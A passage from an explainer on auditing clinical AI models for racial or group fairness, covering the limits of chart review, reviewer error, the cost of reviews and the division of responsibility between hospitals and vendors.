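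The workflow cannot detect wrong readmission labels, because none of its checks compares the records with a better source. Its results support testing each repair separately and reporting several fairness measures, because a developer who reported only the share flagged would have called the first experiment a success.

### When the chart is wrong too

The most serious objection to chart review is that charts and diagnosis codes come from the same care. A reviewer can find a disease that a doctor described but nobody coded, or reject a code entered only to rule a disease out. But if no doctor ordered the test, the chart may contain no sign of the disease. Suppose group B in the worked example had another 60 cases that doctors never diagnosed and the model never flagged. Reviewers would still estimate a true positive rate of 67%, but the real rate would be 50%.

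When doctors often miss a disease, the auditor needs a reference standard that does not depend on their decisions. A hospital could offer a blood test to a random sample of patients, much as UK Biobank took blood from everyone who joined. The auditor would use the same weights. Some patients would decline, so the auditor would need to make assumptions about them or calculate bounds like those for untested patients.

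Charts can also be incomplete because patients receive care elsewhere. In the self-harm study, about half of the patients with a code had no contact with the hospital system around the relevant date, so reviewers could not check their codes. The researchers assumed that the code was as accurate for these patients as for the others. In the Duke study, patients without a recorded recurrence counted only if their charts covered the full three, four or five years. For the five-year analysis, 1,649 of the 3,336 patients qualified. A group whose members often change hospitals or insurers would lose more patients under such a rule.

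Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree. Wang and colleagues required two reviewers to read the same charts until their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, exceeded 0.8. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two agreed on all of the first 30 charts and discussed uncertain cases with a psychiatrist. Agreement does not prove they were right, because two people following the same instructions can make the same mistake. Ideally, reviewers should not know whether the model flagged the patient, since that could influence their judgement.

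Weighting multiplies reviewers' labeling mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly labels one healthy, unflagged patient in group A as ill, the audit counts ten extra missed cases, and the group's estimated true positive rate drops from 67% to 63%. The same mistake in group B adds two missed cases and lowers the rate by less than one point. Having two people review every apparent missed case would catch many of these errors with little extra work, because there are few such cases. The auditor would also need a second review of some charts judged healthy, to catch missed cases that the first reviewer overlooked.

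### What a review costs

The worked example requires 1,480 chart reviews. These would take about 148 hours at the six minutes per chart that Wang and colleagues achieved with highlighting, and about 280 hours without highlighting. They would take 1,480 hours at the pace of the North Carolina reviewers, who needed an hour per chart because they had to check many measurements.

If the reviews of unflagged patients are divided equally between the groups, reviewing only half of the flagged patients would eliminate 200 chart reviews and widen the margin of error on the gap by about half a percentage point. This would also add some uncertainty to the predictive value, but that could be acceptable in an audit focused on missed cases. Infairness could reduce the number of reviews further.

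The cost also has to be weighed against the consequences of acting on a wrong result. A hospital that believed the unweighted figures in the example might lower the threshold for group B to remove a disparity that did not exist. Its nurses would then follow up more healthy patients in that group every year.

### Who would carry out the audits

Hospitals hold the charts, and vendors usually know more about the model and the label used to train it, so a full audit needs both. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, argues that health system leaders have the most direct influence because they decide which AI tools to buy, use and monitor. Runquist calls on them to set up oversight before deploying a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. The article assigns specific decisions to specific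 leadership roles and includes a pre-purchase checklist and sample contract clauses.

The article also considers the US government's narrowing of its requirements, which makes this division of responsibility more important. Even if federal rules do not require an audit, a hospital can make one a condition of purchase. But voluntary audits will probably be least common where money and staff are scarcest. Runquist therefore proposes a tiered approach for small health systems and safety-net systems, which treat many patients with little or no insurance.

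Few small hospitals will have 1,300 true cases in each group, so most cannot detect a five-point gap on their own, even with more funding. They could review their own charts under a shared protocol and combine the results. Combined results could hide a problem at one hospital, so each would still need to look for large gaps among its own patients.

A contract should also require the vendor to store the scores of all patients, including those the model did not flag. If the system keeps only its alerts, the auditor has no reliable list of unflagged patients to sample.
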